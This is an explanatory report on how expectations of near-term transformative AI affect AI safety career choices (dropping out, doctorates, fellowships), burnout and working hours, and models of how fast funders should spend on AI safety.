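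A degree is valuable partly for the knowledge it gives. Jurković missed advanced statistics. A recent Canadian graduate who wants to work on AI safety found much of the mathematics in his computer science degree valuable, but far less of the computer science. If most of the benefit comes from a few courses, a student who is unsure about staying could take those first and lose less by leaving later.

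Students who leave university early or skip a doctorate also forgo the credential. A forum user replying to Kuperman suspected that degrees would matter more to employers as AI improves, because work tests would become less useful for telling applicants apart. That is plausible, but some AI safety programmes currently ask for few credentials. According to an unofficial copy of Anthropic's notice for its 2026 fellowship, a four-month research programme, applicants need neither a doctorate nor previous experience of machine learning. A programme can still admit mostly people with credentials it doesn't require, so students can't infer much about their chances from the notice.

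Governments have stricter requirements. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what people in the field have written about hiring, notes that some government positions require a particular qualification, such as a law or policy degree. Some also require citizenship or a security clearance. A student who wants one of these jobs may be unable to get it without the degree, so the value of finishing is far above 50%.

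Foreign students who leave university may also have to leave the country, because a student visa generally depends on enrolment. A leave of absence may not solve this. Location matters because people working on US AI policy will probably have to spend much of their time in Washington, according to the same review.

The calculation also works for income, with *g* as the extra pay from finishing. Over 40 years, extra pay of just over 5% makes up for two years of lost wages, ignoring tuition fees and the benefit of having money sooner. If AI takes over most paid work by 2029, the student never recovers those wages. A degree is therefore partly insurance against AI arriving later than that. It protects someone who leaves AI safety after a few years, perhaps because funding runs out or they dislike the work, and has to compete for ordinary jobs.

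### Leaving for a job and leaving to look for one

When friends ask Jurković whether they should drop out, he asks what they would drop out to do. If they have a full-time job in AI safety to go to, he tells them to take it. If they plan to study on their own and look for work, he hesitates. He thinks university is a good place to wait, because a student can keep learning and applying without a gap in their résumé. He also thinks it makes sense to leave for a place in a strong research programme. The reply to Kuperman gave nearly the same advice, strongly discouraging almost anyone from dropping out without an excellent alternative.

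A student without an offer should be cautious about leaving, even if they expect transformative AI very soon. If it arrives by the end of 2028, a year of unsuccessful applications would use up about half of the time left. Offers are also hard to get. Many people enter the field through fellowships, which are short, paid research programmes with a mentor. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many of these programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. An applicant with an independent 3% chance at each of ten programmes would have about a 26% chance of getting into at least one. Strong applicants have better odds, but the chances are not really independent, because the same weaknesses may lead several programmes to reject someone.

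Rejection is weak evidence that someone lacks ability. According to the review, even the best assessments of candidates predict job performance only moderately well, and staff at programmes with thousands of applicants have very little time for each one. A promising student may therefore need to apply several times, which is easier while they still have a place at university.

Students can also find openings through university groups. Khire, yix and colleagues (2026) report in *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026* that the group placed at least 15 members in AI safety roles that academic year. They call the year an outlier, so other groups probably won't match it.

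Some students have partly disengaged from their studies before they decide whether to drop out. One Georgia Tech student, considering leaving after his first year, estimated his engagement with his studies at about 65% of his maximum in the first semester and 40% in the second, and expected it to fall to about 15% in the next. His realistic alternative to dropping out was taking roughly one class. Leaving frees little time for a student in that position, who would also learn little by staying. The main things at stake are the credential and the chance to return to full-time study.

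Many universities let students take a leave of absence and return later, as the former master's student in *Should i drop uni, because of AI?* points out. For the first year, leave frees as much time as withdrawing. If the job ends or forecasts move later, the student can return having lost about a year. A student with a job offer therefore has good reason to ask for leave before withdrawing, and to find out how long the university will hold their place and whether any scholarship will still be available.

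Leaving university early makes sense under a wide range of forecasts for a student who has a job offer and an agreed leave of absence. The student gains working time if AI arrives early and loses little if it arrives late. Permanent withdrawal is harder to justify if AI arrives late, unless the university refuses leave or the job is clearly better training than the degree.

### Doctorates

A doctorate takes longer than finishing a bachelor's degree, but doctoral students can produce useful research while they train.

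*Why you shouldn't do a PhD* says a doctorate takes 3 to 7 years, depending on the country, so someone who began in autumn 2027 would finish between 2030 and 2034. It also argues that doctoral students learn slowly, because a project can last months or years and the student finds out whether it was any good long after it ends. Students may meet their supervisor once a week, and the supervisor may not be an expert on the topic. A company or nonprofit usually offers more frequent contact with a manager, although the essay accepts that having a great mentor matters most.

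Critics of doctorates raise two further problems specific to AI. University researchers find it harder to work on the most advanced models, which matters more if AGI is near, because it would then probably be developed from those models. Students may also not find a supervisor who will let them work on safety.

However, a doctorate gives years of practice at choosing research questions and working on them independently, and it can lead to senior posts. Supporters argue that experienced researchers may become more valuable as the field grows, because many new members are junior and need direction. They also think personal fit matters much more than timelines, since some people flourish as doctoral students and others are miserable. Critics agree that fit matters but give timelines more weight than supporters do.

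The earlier calculation helps to show who is right. Suppose a doctorate takes five years, during which the student does a share *a* of the useful work they would have done in a job. The doctorate leads to more useful work than the job if *T* is greater than 5 + 5(1 − *a*)/*g*. The table gives this threshold in years from the start of the doctorate.

| Useful work during the doctorate, compared with a job | 25% improvement afterwards | 50% improvement | 100% improvement |
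|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 years | 15 years | 10 years |
| Half as much | 15 years | 10 years | 7.5 years |
| 80% as much | 9 years | 7 years | 6 years |

The choice depends on both fit and timelines. Fit affects how much good research the student does and how much they improve, which together can move the break-even point from 25 years to 6. Whether the student will have 6 years or 25 depends on timelines. If AI arrives by the end of 2028, nobody who starts a doctorate in 2027 will finish in time, and only the research they do along the way will count. In the middle case, a doctorate usually needs to include a lot of valuable safety research to be the better choice. In the late case, it can be worthwhile even if the thesis contributes little, provided the training is good. On Ord's March forecast, there is an 80% chance of still having time to use a qualification that takes five years.

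Doctoral students can also leave if they change their minds, and leaving a doctorate is easier than getting into one, which is a reason to start. Some people argue that if a student's timelines shorten because AGI has arrived, it will be too late to switch, whereas someone who takes a job now can still apply for a doctorate if AI turns out to be slow. But evidence for shorter timelines may come before AGI does. In 2026 several forecasters moved their medians by years on evidence of faster AI research, and a doctoral student could have left in response.

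A person who has never done research can first test their fit through an internship or a short project, which takes months. They may learn more from this about whether to do a doctorate than from revising their AI timelines again.

Employers' accounts of their needs offer some support for long training. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, which drew on 31 interviews, reported that in 2024 large AI companies wanted experienced "Iterators", people with a machine learning background who are good at running experiments, to work through a backlog of research. It also reported that organisations with 10 to 30 staff gave priority to both Iterators and "Amplifiers", who communicate and manage well.

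By late 2025 the shortage of senior people had become a central problem. MATS, a nonprofit that runs one of the most prestigious AI safety fellowships, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. It concluded that organisations are extremely selective in hiring because they lack senior researchers who can supervise junior ones. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* adds that organisations look for people who can contribute with little supervision.

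A doctorate is one way to become that kind of researcher, but several years in a good team could be another. The employers described abilities that someone can have without a doctorate. According to the review, research managers are particularly hard to find, and a person can be a great research manager without being a great researcher. A doctorate begun in 2027 also won't ease the shortage until 2030 at the earliest.

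Experience in other fields doesn't make it easy to enter AI safety either. In *New talent is coming to AI safety*, 13 people with an average of 15 years' professional experience described entering the field as the most complicated career change they had made. This may be partly because organisations want both experience and detailed knowledge of AI safety. Students who leave university to start work immediately usually have little experience, and a doctorate on an unrelated topic teaches little about AI safety.

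### The jobs open to people who hurry

The number of people trying to enter AI safety appears to be growing faster than the number of stable jobs. By one 2025 estimate, the field had about 1,100 full-time posts, 600 of them technical. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete research fellowships in 2026.

The 1,100 is the number of people employed at one time, while the 2,000 to 2,500 fellowship places are spread over a year, so the figures do not mean that there are two fellows for every job. If the average fellowship lasted four months, those places would amount to about 670 to 830 years of full-time work. Some people also take more than one place. Of 647 alumni of nine fellowships, 21.5% had done another such programme at some point.

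The count of jobs is probably too low as well. It covers only people at organisations that describe themselves as working on AI safety, so it misses many academics and others who do similar work elsewhere. It lists 10 people at one Berkeley research centre where a staff member counted about 18 doing technical work. It also overcounts in places, listing 25 people at a Cambridge centre where a researcher thought perhaps only a quarter of the work was relevant to transformative AI.

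Comparing new fellows with new jobs is more useful. The same estimator put the field at about 400 full-time posts in 2022, so it grew by roughly 40% a year to reach 1,100. Another year at that rate would add about 440 posts, or one for every five people expected to complete a fellowship in 2026. If the field were twice as large and growing equally fast, there would be one new post for every two or three fellows. Some jobs will also open up when people leave, and some fellows will return to a degree or an existing job. Even so, someone who gives up a degree for a fellowship cannot count on a permanent job afterwards.

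Most advertised jobs are unsuitable for beginners. In *AIS Hiring Snapshot*, which covers eight AI safety organisations, 6% of open roles were accessible to people early in their careers and 46% had explicitly senior titles. A role counted as accessible if its title was marked as junior or its description asked for no more than two years' experience. Most of the other titles did not indicate seniority, so some of those jobs may also have been open to beginners. But organisations often fill senior posts through personal contacts without advertising them, so the true share of junior jobs could be even smaller.

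Fellowships' published results look much better. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, MATS reports that 80% of its pre-2025 alumni went on to work on AI safety and 10% founded organisations in the field. Chris Clay's wider summary also found about 80%, though Clay warned that the figure might be unreliable. According to the review, the true share across all fellowships is probably lower, especially for short or remote ones. MATS's prestige may help its alumni find jobs, and earlier alumni looked for work before fellowships grew to their present size.

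Working on AI safety can also mean moving from one temporary position to another. MATS followed up 18 fellows from one cohort five months after their funded extensions ended. Six were doing independent research, four were studying for doctorates, three worked at established organisations and three were unemployed. The group is far too small to give reliable percentages, but it shows that someone could stay in the field without a stable job, and that for some people a fellowship leads to a doctorate rather than replacing one.

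The fellowship run by Anthropic, a large employer, may offer the clearest route to a permanent job. Over 40% of its first group of fellows joined the company full-time, according to the copy of its notice, and many others found safety jobs elsewhere. A company that can hire its own trainees will get more of them into permanent jobs than a nonprofit that has to place them with other organisations.

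Pay is often reasonable during a fellowship. MATS offers $5,000 a month plus housing, meals and travel, and Anthropic's notice lists $3,850 a week. Pivotal, a London programme, pays £6,000 for nine weeks, or £8,000 to senior fellows, and funds strong projects for up to six more months. The greater difficulty is having to compete for a new position every few months, which can be stressful and leaves less time for research. MATS is also moving to three fellowships a year, so more fellows will need positions afterwards.

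Students don't always have to leave university to do AI safety research. Pivotal's 2026 summer programme ran from 29 June to 28 August, which fits within many universities' summer breaks. A student could do research there, find out whether they are good at it and return in the autumn, either to finish the degree or to request leave if they are offered a longer position.

AI progress could make this route harder. The people MATS interviewed thought automation was raising the standard that human researchers have to meet. If AI can do most junior research by 2028, a student who graduates then may find few entry-level jobs, while one who starts work in 2027 will have had a year or more to learn from experienced colleagues. This is a reason to leave early, but only for students who can find a supervisor now, and the field's greatest shortage is of senior researchers with time to supervise.

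People can also enter AI safety through operations jobs, such as managing programmes and recruitment. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* describes these jobs as among the hardest to fill. Openings attract hundreds of applicants, but almost none meet the organisations' expectations, often because they don't know the field well enough. Few programmes train people for this work. An undergraduate can gain some of the experience they need by running a university AI safety group, without leaving their degree.

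## Long hours, burnout and decisions made in a hurry

People who already work on AI safety have to decide how hard to push themselves. Believing that little time remains can exhaust them until they work badly or leave the field. It can also lead them to consider fewer options, because people who feel rushed have less patience for rest, curiosity, second opinions and plans that take years. The evidence on exhaustion comes mostly from small surveys, and the evidence on judgement is almost all personal testimony.

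### How common burnout is

In August 2026 Julian Hazell, who works on AI safety, wrote a forum post about how anxious he and many of his peers were. His figures came from a survey discussed on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation. The team of Spencer Greenberg, who runs the self-improvement website ClearerThinking.org, had asked people in high-impact fields which psychological challenges from a list they faced in their work.

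The median respondent chose six problems. The most common was difficulty switching off from work (68%), followed by imposter syndrome (60%), burnout (59%), guilt (56%) and anxiety or worry (54%). About half (52%) said these problems at least moderately reduced their effectiveness, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. Very few appeared to have a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder.

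Only 60 to 110 people answered each question, and some of them worked on animal welfare or other causes. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* (2026) describes the respondents as self-selected. Even with a random sample of 80, the 68% figure would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. People who are struggling may be keener to answer such a survey, while those who have burned out and left are less likely to receive it, so the true rates could be higher or lower. Greenberg also says that "burnout" in the survey could mean anything from lost motivation to being too stressed to function.

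Bene, a forum user from outside the field, replied to Hazell with figures for early-career academics, which an AI model had found.

| Problem | Greenberg's survey | Early-career academics |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off from work | 68% | 78% put work–life balance among their top five concerns |
| Imposter syndrome | 60% | 42% had frequent imposter thoughts |
| Anxiety | 54% | 39% had symptoms of an anxiety disorder; 17% in another study |
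| Hopelessness or depression | 29% | 24% and 26.5% had depressive symptoms in two studies |
| Loneliness or isolation | 32% | 24% were severely lonely, during the Covid pandemic |
| Thoughts of leaving | 45% had considered leaving or cutting back | 51% had considered leaving because of their mental health |

The two columns measure different things. People with fairly mild anxiety might tick "anxiety or worry" on a list but not score above the threshold on a symptom questionnaire, so the higher figure for anxiety does not show that people in AI safety are worse off. The academics may well be worse off on clinical symptoms. The comparison still makes it plausible that much of the strain in AI safety is ordinary for ambitious young people in competitive research jobs.

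Other surveys provide little evidence of how common mental health problems are. *EA mental health survey results and analysis* covered 303 members of the effective altruism (EA) community but warned readers not to take its estimates at face value. *2021 EA mental health survey results* had 352 responses, but its survey was aimed at people with mental health problems, so it cannot show how common those problems are. Burnout may also be rising outside AI safety. Lenny's Newsletter's *How tech workers actually feel about AI in 2026* (2026) reported record burnout among technology workers, although its survey was only in its second year.

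Hazell also had an AI model estimate how much work the field loses to mental health problems. The estimate was 6–7% of total output, with an 80% interval of roughly 3–13%. Hazell, who had only skimmed the calculation, guessed that the real loss was larger. One reader replied that believing AI safety work is extremely important causes both the stress and much of the effort. If so, caring less would reduce the stress, but people would also get less work done.

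### Do short timelines cause the strain?

None of these figures compare people who expect advanced AI soon with people who don't. The closest comparison is in *Positive effects of EA on mental health* (2025), by the community health team at the Centre for Effective Altruism. In a large 2022 survey, most respondents said involvement in effective altruism had a neutral or positive effect on their mental health. Answers did not differ significantly between people focused on near-term causes and people focused on the long-term future. The second group includes many of those worried about AI.

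This is weak evidence that short timelines are harmless. Someone can care about the long-term future and still expect transformative AI in 2060. The survey also predates most of the recent shift towards earlier forecasts, and people the community had made miserable were less likely to still be in it to respond.

There are several other possible causes of the strain:

- **Insecure jobs.** One reader of Hazell's post argued that AI safety has similar problems to academia despite being better funded, which would suggest that the subject itself is partly to blame. Bene answered that many people in AI safety also move between fellowships and short grants. The shortage of stable jobs supports Bene on this point, so the similar rates can't isolate the effect of worrying about AI.
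- **Youth.** *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* suggests that many people enter the field before they know how hard they can work or how to set boundaries. In the 2022 survey, however, younger people reported slightly larger mental health benefits from effective altruism.
- **Selection.** People who worry easily may be more likely to choose this work. *Translation and validation of the artificial intelligence anxiety scale in German* found a correlation of 0.34 between anxiety about AI and general anxiety symptoms among 3,270 people. General anxiety could make people fear AI, or the reverse, and the scale did not measure timelines.

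Individual accounts also differ. In the forum thread *How have shorter AI timelines been affecting you and how*, one person described seeking counselling after their timelines shortened by about 20 years within a few months, and compared the experience to receiving a terminal diagnosis. Another, who had worked 50 to 70 hours a week on projects related to AI safety, said they would work about as hard if their timelines were 5 years shorter or 15 years longer. They blamed their past burnout mainly on their working environment.

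Long hours may not be the main cause of burnout. At Constellation, one newcomer burned out quickly and returned to a more conventional career. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* suggests that workload alone did not explain this. The newcomer already had trouble separating work from the rest of life, and in the San Francisco Bay Area people talked about AI at lunch, at home and at evening events. A senior programme manager suggested that the moral stakes make it harder to stop, even for people who don't work the longest hours.

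Working on the problem can also help. Rodriguez (2026), who hosted the podcast episode, reports that some respondents found passively dreading AI worse than working on it, and became less anxious once they had something concrete to do.

To measure how timelines affect burnout, researchers would need to track the same people's forecasts, job security and burnout over time, and see whether burnout rises after a forecast moves earlier. Until someone does this, it's reasonable to think short timelines add to the strain for some people, but nobody can say by how much.

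### When a sprint is worth the risk

In a 2022 forum discussion, one AI safety researcher tentatively argued that high levels of burnout might be acceptable. The researcher thought some people are good enough to hire if they work obsessively for 60 hours a week but not if they work 35. These people might do the most good by trying the longer week, even if they later burned out and left permanently. The argument is stronger if many more people will join the field later, because that makes work done now more valuable.

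A simple model shows how this depends on the time left. Suppose steady work produces 1 unit a year and sprinting produces 1.4, but people who sprint leave permanently at a constant rate of 0.25 a year. About 22% of those still working will then leave in any given year. The chance that someone is still working after *t* years is e^(−0.25*t*), so their expected output over *T* years is

1.4 × (1 − e^(−0.25*T*)) / 0.25 = 5.6(1 − e^(−0.25*T*)).

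These numbers are illustrative. The table counts from the start of 2027.

| Useful work ends | Years | Steady output | Expected sprint output | Chance the sprinter is still working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2028 | 2 | 2 | 2.2 | 61% |
| End of 2029 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 47% |
| End of 2031 | 5 | 5 | 4.0 | 29% |
| End of 2035 | 9 | 9 | 5.0 | 11% |
| End of 2046 | 20 | 20 | 5.6 | Under 1% |

The sprint stays ahead of steady work for only about 2.9 years. Its lead peaks after about 16 months at just a quarter of a unit, or three months of steady work. After ten years the sprint has produced 5.1 units, compared with 10 from steady work. A sprint therefore gains a little in the early case and loses most of a career in the late case. In the middle case it roughly breaks even if AI arrives in 2029 and loses heavily if AI arrives near 2035.

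In this model, someone who knew the arrival date would do best to work steadily until about 16 months beforehand and then sprint. Similarly, one forum commenter would push past their normal limits if only one year were left, but thought that doing so now seemed like a bad idea.

Nobody knows when AI will arrive, though. Suppose someone thinks it will take either two years or nine, and plans to sprint for two years and then slow down. If AI arrives in two years, they gain 0.2 units of work. If it takes nine, they can expect to lose about 2.6, because there is a 39% chance that they will have left before they slow down. They would need to be about 93% sure of the earlier date for the plan to be worthwhile. If each unit of work did ten times as much good in the early case, 56% would be enough.

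The result also depends heavily on the leaving rate. At 0.10 a year, the sprint stays ahead for about 7 years. With the original leaving rate for sprinters, but with steady workers also leaving at 0.05 a year, the sprint stays ahead for 3.7 years instead of 2.9. The survey's 45% can't be used as the leaving rate, because thinking about cutting back is very different from leaving. Some people also recover and return, which makes a sprint less harmful than the model implies, but others don't. One person who had changed career to do effective altruist work wrote that it went badly for years, and that they could no longer do their old job as well as before.

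Support might lower the rate at which people leave. Rethink Wellbeing runs group programmes based on cognitive behavioural therapy, which more than 150 people have joined so far. It reports large improvements in wellbeing over 12 weeks, and its operations lead says the programme could add 4 to 8 productive hours a week. That estimate isn't independent, and some participants might have improved anyway.

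No one has a good estimate of how much a sprint adds, either. A 60-hour week has 1.7 times as many hours as a 35-hour week, so the model's figure of 1.4 means that each extra hour is a little over half as productive as a normal one. In a separate forum discussion, one person claimed that productivity drops quickly after 40 hours, and that long weeks backfire after about 12 weeks. Another had worked long weeks for much longer and doubted this. A third thought the research justified only a weak default, which personal experience could easily override. If sprinting added just 10% to output, it would stay ahead of a normal schedule for less than ten months.

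Part of this calculation doesn't apply to the researcher's hiring example. If someone can't get the job at 35 hours a week, the alternative to sprinting may be no AI safety work at all, so sprinting looks better however much time remains. Anna Salamon, who co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that ran workshops on clear thinking, disputed this in the same discussion. She argued that a person who is barely good enough to hire adds only the difference between their work and the next candidate's, and takes up scarce management time, while someone outside the project could still find other ways to help. Her reply is strongest when a job has many good applicants and weaker when nobody else can do it.

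Salamon accepted that 60-hour weeks would make sense if one engineering project would decide the outcome and a person's work would matter for only a year or two. She thought the situation in 2022 was different because timelines were probably longer than five years, people new to the field would become more useful with experience, and nobody knew which safety strategies would work. Someone who accepts the November 2026 forecasts could reject her view of timelines and still agree with the other two points.

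She also thought it reasonable for someone to try a 60-hour week to see whether it suited them, but not to plan to work themselves to exhaustion.

### What urgency does to judgement

Salamon's main concern was the quality of people's thinking. A field that is still unsure what to do needs people who notice when a project no longer makes sense and will say so, even if they lose face. She expected people who average 35 hours a week to do this more than those who average 60. She argued that people who work very long hours for long periods often give up important personal goals without noticing, and may then find it harder to care sincerely about anything. She also thought that treating people mainly as a supply of labour would make them more afraid and less willing to share their real views.

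Much of this is intuition, as Salamon said. She added that a 35-hour week can also do harm if people can stick to it only by shutting out how much the work matters. But she identifies a risk that the sprint model omits. Tiredness may slow an engineer's coding, but it may also cause a research lead to spend a year on the wrong project. If long hours make bad choices of direction even slightly more likely, people in senior jobs have more reason to protect their rest, even though those jobs usually bring the most pressure.

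Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, has seen a different problem among its volunteers. Some get frustrated with protests, which need cooperation and start small. They would rather make a viral video, which one person can do in days but which usually achieves little. They tell her that her three-to-six-year strategy means she isn't taking the danger seriously, although she expects it to bring benefits throughout that time.

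Elmore suspects that many people repeat "three years" to themselves as a way of coping, because it means they only have to endure the work until they succeed or die. She thinks some become so burnt out that they start to see an advantage in dying. She wants activists to prepare for a long campaign and live good lives while they do their part. She runs an organisation that needs volunteers to stay, so she has an interest in urging patience, but she also sees what impatient volunteers do. When a reader asked whether anyone should prepare for the shortest timelines, she replied that if nothing useful could work within three years, people should do things that take longer. Her reply doesn't rule out well-chosen urgent work, since some useful things can be done within three years.

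Urgency can also damage everyday management. At Constellation, several newcomers were surprised that senior people who were excellent in a crisis could be unreliable about ordinary tasks. Expectations were unclear, and people forgot work that wasn't urgent. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* suggests that a field built around high stakes may reward people for responding to emergencies more than for giving clear instructions and useful feedback. A junior researcher can lose a week to not knowing what their manager wants, and that loss should matter most to people who expect short timelines.

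Greenberg warns against constantly checking the news. Fear prepares people for short bursts of drastic action, and he thinks it harms their health, rest and judgement if it lasts for months. He guesses that at least 97% of the time, an alarming AI story only reminds readers of a danger they already knew about. He recommends choosing a few trusted sources and ignoring the rest. That suits most people in the field, though someone whose job is to respond to new AI models needs to follow events more closely.

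### MIRI and CFAR

In 2021, Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, published an account of her time at and around MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR). She described an environment in which many people expected AGI soon and researchers kept much of their work secret. She had a psychotic episode in 2017 and believed that this environment had contributed to it.

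She also said she had been discouraged from writing a blog post estimating when AI would arrive, on the grounds that open discussion could make it arrive sooner. If that is right, fear that AI would arrive soon made it harder for people to check whether that was likely.

Some people who knew the organisations did not recognise Taylor's description of their culture, and the blogger Scott Alexander attributed more of the harm to a separate social circle that she belonged to. Taylor disagreed. She described secrecy, social pressure and short timelines together, so we can't tell from her account how much harm the timelines did. Her account is better evidence that people can become less willing to discuss a forecast once they have built their lives and work around it.

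Salamon has described making a milder version of the same mistake. In 2009 she told herself she needed to work hard for only about five years, or perhaps ten, because by then so many others would have joined that her own contribution would be negligible. Cutting corners therefore seemed acceptable. Thirteen years later, she still thought her contribution mattered. She had misjudged how long her work would matter, which even someone with an accurate AI timeline could do.

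### Working fast and living slowly

Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, who writes about AI risk, thinks people trying to reduce it should work as though time is short, but shouldn't live that way. She worries that constantly thinking about the end would make her care less about a friend's engagement or a death in the family, because both matter partly for the decades that follow. She also warns that people who believe they have very little time may see every opportunity as one of the last, and so act impulsively and overlook options whose benefits take longer to appear.

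She admits that her approach involves a kind of denial. Her friend, the philosopher Rafael Ruiz, thinks that is a reason to reject it. He replied that people who believe the next few years could decide humanity's future should live fast as well as work fast. He argued that they could use an hour at the pub to influence events instead, and he thinks delay could do far more harm than keeping up the pace would do to them personally.

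Ruiz's argument relies heavily on treating time as interchangeable, which sets burnout aside. If an evening off makes the next day's work better, working through it gains less than it seems to. He describes himself as psychologically unusual because he enjoys global questions more than weddings or evenings with friends. He wasn't working directly on AI safety, and said he would give very different advice if he were. Someone in the field might do better to study one topic deeply.

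Their disagreement is therefore mostly about how people should spend their free time. Hastings-Woodhouse's approach depends on being able to stop thinking about work, which 68% of Greenberg's respondents found difficult. Ruiz's approach has a different risk. One reader who had experienced mania pointed out that urgency, long hours and a sense of special importance can also be symptoms of it, and that people may struggle to tell the difference when their work really could be important. Anyone with a history of mania therefore has a strong reason to slow down, whatever they believe about AI.

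### When to reconsider the pace

Someone who works long hours because of short timelines needs a way to tell when to stop. The writer Valentine suspected that fear was shaping some beliefs about AI doom in the community around the online forum LessWrong. He proposed that its members reconsider in 2028, and perhaps relax, if the disaster they feared hadn't happened by then.

Other members objected that many of them had never confidently expected AGI before 2028, so a quiet year would not prove them wrong. Valentine conceded that he had misunderstood their predictions. Another reader pointed out that people can be terrified whether or not AI is close, so their fear is little evidence of how accurate their forecasts are. Similarly, feeling better after a holiday is not evidence that AI is further away.

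A shared date would work better for people who accept the November 2026 forecasts, because those predict a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. Anyone working 60-hour weeks for that reason could agree now to review their hours in January 2028 if no such system exists by then. To find out sooner whether the hours are sustainable, they could ask colleagues after three months whether their work has improved, and check whether they still take time off and listen to people who disagree with them.

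## Models of how fast to spend money on AI safety

Unlike working hours, money can be saved for later and earn a return. A funder who expects transformative AI soon has to decide how much of that return to give up by spending now. Several researchers have modeled this decision mathematically. They agree that funders should spend faster if AI is likely to arrive sooner, but the best rates they found range from zero to about 35% of a funder's capital each year.

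### The case for waiting

Patient philanthropy means investing money now to give more later. Much of the theory comes from Philip Trammell, an economist at Oxford. He concluded in *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (Trammell, 2020) that patient funders should invest most of their resources in most circumstances. He explained his reasons in a podcast interview, *Phil Trammell on how becoming a 'patient philanthropist' might allow you to...* (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020).

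Trammell's simplest reason for giving later is that investments grow. The US stock market has returned over 7% a year for the past century. At that rate money doubles about every ten years, so after 100 years a funder would have roughly 1,000 times as much to give. Waiting also gives donors time to learn. Someone giving 200 years ago could not have paid for bed nets to prevent malaria, because nobody had invented them or knew about germs. Trammell adds that the present is unlikely to be the time in history when money can do the most good.

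There are also good reasons to give now. A war could destroy the fund, a government could seize it, or its future trustees might not share the donor's values. Humanity could go extinct before the trustees spend anything. Good opportunities can disappear, for example if everyone becomes so rich that donations achieve little.

Trammell thought patient funders should save their money for crises with unusually long-lasting effects. He did not think the Covid pandemic was a reason for them to start spending, because most of the damage would fall within a few years and governments and less patient donors would therefore be willing to pay for the response. Transformative AI could easily have such long-lasting effects, so a funder could accept his argument and still spend heavily on AI safety now.

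The case for waiting is also easier to make for charities that help poor people than for AI safety. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* concedes that there is no simple model of how the cost of reducing existential risk changes over time. Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, objects that a donor could give $10 billion now to poor people, who could invest it themselves. This objection doesn't apply to AI safety funders, because they pay for work that protects everyone, including people not yet born.

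### Patience about future lives

Economists call someone patient if they have little or no pure time preference, which means they care equally, or almost equally, about a person's welfare whether that person lives now or in 200 years. *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell, 2024) cites a survey of donors in the effective altruism community in which 44% of 377 respondents had no pure time preference.

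This kind of patience does not by itself tell a funder to save. Trammell's paper starts with a standard formula for someone spending down a fixed sum of money. The best share to spend each year is

α = (*r*γ − *r* + δ)/γ,

where *r* is the investment return, δ is the rate at which the person discounts the future, and γ measures how quickly the returns to spending diminish. With square-root returns, where four times the spending does twice as much good, γ is ½ and the formula becomes 2δ − *r*. With logarithmic returns, γ is 1 and the best share is simply δ.

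If money becomes useless once transformative AI arrives, a constant yearly chance of arrival acts as a discount rate and can be added to δ. The table applies the formula to a funder with no pure time preference and an investment return of 7%.

| Yearly chance that AI arrives | Median wait | Best yearly spending with square-root returns | With logarithmic returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | Always better to wait longer | 2% |
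| 5% | 14 years | 3% | 5% |
| 10% | 7 years | 13% | 10% |
| 20% | 3.5 years | 33% | 20% |

A perfectly patient funder who sees a 20% chance of AI each year should therefore spend 20–33% of their capital annually. A funder who discounts future welfare by 5% a year but sees no such risk should spend only 3–5%. The patient funder spends several times faster because of their forecast.

Spending and saving are also harder to separate than the formula implies. A grant that trains ten researchers may leave the field with more resources than investing the same money in an index fund would. If the effective altruism community has grown by 10–25% a year, as Taylor and MacAskill report, paying for recruitment could be a better investment than shares while that growth lasts. A patient funder could reasonably pay for training now and save less.

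How fast a funder should spend also depends on other funders. In the main part of his paper, Trammell studies two funders who care about the same cause but discount the future at different rates. In the simplest version, the less patient funder pays for everything at first and the more patient one pays for everything later. The less patient funder has an advantage because they can spend quickly, knowing that the other will cover the later years.

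Different AI timelines could divide funders in a similar way, with those who expect AI soon paying for work now and the rest saving. The comparison is inexact because the funders in Trammell's model disagree about what they value, and neither is mistaken. Funders with different forecasts could learn from each other and change their minds.

### A two-period example

A small example shows how much a funder should adjust its budget for the chance that advanced AI arrives early, and how much it loses by misjudging that chance.

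Suppose a funder has one unit of money to divide between now and a second period. Whatever they save grows by a factor *R* before the second period, and spending has square-root returns in each. With probability *p*, AI arrives before the second period and the saved money is wasted. If the funder spends a share *x* now, the expected value is

√*x* + (1 − *p*)√(*R*(1 − *x*)).

At the best value of *x*, moving a little more money from one period to the other gains nothing. This gives

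*x* = 1/(1 + (1 − *p*)²*R*).

Suppose *R* is 1.5, which is about five years of growth at 8.5% a year. The funder should then spend 51% now if *p* is 0.2, Ord's figure for the next five years, and 94% if *p* is 0.8. Even if *p* is 0, the funder should spend 40% now, because the first grants in each period do the most good.

Using either answer when the other is right loses about 14% of the value, which is small for such a large mistake about the date. The loss is small because returns grow with the square root of spending. A funder who spends 94% now pays for many mediocre projects, and the 6% they save still covers the best projects later.

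A funder does even better by compromising and spending 73%, the best share for *p* = 0.5. The loss is then only about 3% if the right probability was 0.2, and 5% if it was 0.8. A funder who doesn't trust any forecast therefore has a strong reason to avoid an extreme budget.

The result depends on the assumptions about returns. If every unit of spending did the same amount of good, the funder should save everything when *p* is below one third and spend everything when it is above, so a small change in the forecast could reverse the whole budget. The example also assumes that work done now stays useful. If that work lost half its value by the second period, the best share to spend now would fall from 51% to 27% at *p* = 0.2 but barely change at *p* = 0.8.

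### Cook and Corlouer's model

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, October 2022) presents a more detailed model, in which a single funder controls all the philanthropic money for AI safety and wants to maximise the chance that AGI goes well. Each year the funder can save money, spend it on research or spend it on influence over the people developing AI. Influence includes personal contacts at AI companies as well as laws.

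Capital, *M*, grows with investment returns and shrinks with spending. If *a* is yearly spending on research and *b* is yearly spending on influence, then

d*M*/d*t* = *rM* − *a* − *b*.

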